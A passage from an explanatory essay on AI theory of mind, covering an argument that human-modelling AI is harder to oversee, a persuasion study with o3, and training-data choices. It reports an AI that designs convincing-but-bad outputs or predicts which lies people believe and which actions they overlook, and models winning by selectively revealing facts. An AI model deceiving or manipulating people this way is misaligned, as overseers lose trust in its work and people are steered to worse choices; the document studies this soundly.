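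Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that researchers should put more work into advanced AI that does not model people at all. One of their reasons is that a system's work is harder to check if the system models people. They imagine asking an AI to design a city's transport network, which people will judge by whether it looks good to them. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it also knows what people find convincing, it may produce a bad design that looks good.

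A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of possible designs are good, and all the good ones look good. If 10% of the bad designs also look good, a design that looks good has a 71% chance of being good (0.20/0.28). If the system's knowledge of people raises that 10% to 50%, the chance falls to 33% (0.20/0.60).

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A system that pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous if it understands people, because it can predict which lies they will believe and which of its actions they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video.

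They accept that avoiding such models is difficult. It is hard to turn a vague wish into a precise task without knowing anything about the person who has it, and even puzzles contain traces of their designers. Avoiding models of people would also make it harder for people to supervise a system's reasoning, since a system that learns under human supervision will learn about its supervisors.

This argument has limited force for today's assistants, which have already learned from enormous amounts of human text and need to understand requests to be of much use. It is more persuasive for specialised systems, such as those that design materials or prove theorems, which may not need to know what people believe.

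### Persuasion with and without theory of mind

The risk of manipulation that better theory of mind would add depends on whether persuasion requires theory of mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose policy A over policies B and C. The target initially prefers C, but would prefer B if they knew all the facts. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others.

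In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other half, the persuader had to find out by asking. The first experiment used a simple program as the target. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best policy given what it knew. The later experiments used people, who followed assigned values in the second and their own in the third. These are the percentages of games that human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 won:

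| Target | Human, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind hidden | Human, target's mind shown | o3, target's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| Person with assigned values | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| Person with own values | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

Against the program, o3 did well when it could read the target's mental states and no better than chance when it had to ask about them. This resembles the gap between naming a mental state and using it, because the model again did much better once someone had written the state down. People asked the program more questions and revealed fewer facts, which suggests they chose facts to suit the target. Moore and colleagues note that o3 may have failed for other reasons, such as weak planning or a poor fit with an uncooperative partner.

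With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, and reliably better when it could see the target's mental states. It still revealed far more facts than people did and asked few questions. Moore and colleagues also gave the program the facts from o3's games in the second experiment where the target's mental states were hidden. Those facts would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Human targets were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered information and often went along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. In the second experiment, human targets almost never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made.

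So a model can persuade people without working out what they think, and making models worse at theory of mind would not prevent this kind of misuse. Giving models a written record of someone's beliefs and values may matter more, as o3 won far more often against the program when it was given one. The evidence for this is weaker with human targets. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference between 43% and 94% was no longer statistically significant under looser rules for excluding games. o3 also dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at finding out what a person thinks.

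### Choosing training data

A developer who wants an assistant to notice Anna's mistake could add training text in which one person misunderstands a request and realises what they missed, and the other explains what they wanted. Customer-service logs, workplace messages and advice forums probably contain many such exchanges. People writing there state their beliefs and goals close to the requests that came from them, and later messages show whether the other person guessed those beliefs and goals correctly. Using these sources would raise privacy questions that novels do not.

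The examples should include unusual requests from people who are not mistaken. If every unusual request in the training data came from a mistake, a model could learn to question all of them. Tests should include both kinds of case too. In one version, Anna hasn't seen the email about the delay, and in another she has read it and wants to meet a friend at the airport for breakfast. An assistant that warns her about the delay in both versions has not worked out what she knows.

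Filtering is harder to justify. A filter for verbs such as "think" would miss most text about minds, including accounts of how to deceive people. Removing whole topics could harm helpful skills more than harmful ones. When Matlin and colleagues trained a model to unlearn text about social life, it became worse at recognising hints, a skill an assistant needs when users don't complain directly out of politeness. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that modelling people should be done very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one. A partial filter could produce an assistant that misreads its users but can still persuade them.

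Before changing a whole corpus, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same conversations, removing the sentences that state beliefs and goals for one copy, and compare them on three measures. The first is how often users get what they wanted, including when their request is based on a mistake. The second is how often the model asks a needless question or doubts a user who is right. The third is how well it persuades people to choose something worse for them, with and without a record of their beliefs. Moore and colleagues' game would need new payoffs for this, because their human targets seldom lost anything by being persuaded.

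Nobody yet knows how many sentences stating mental states to add to training text, at what stage of training to add them, or whether the same amount would suit small and large models. The results from Gong and colleagues are a reason to start with only a few, since fine-tuning on stories about beliefs left their Llama model no better at helping users and lowered its ratings for ethical conduct. Notes about the user improved a coding agent without retraining, so they may be an easier way to get some of the same benefit. Users can also read, correct and delete these notes, which they can't do with what a model has learned from its corpus.
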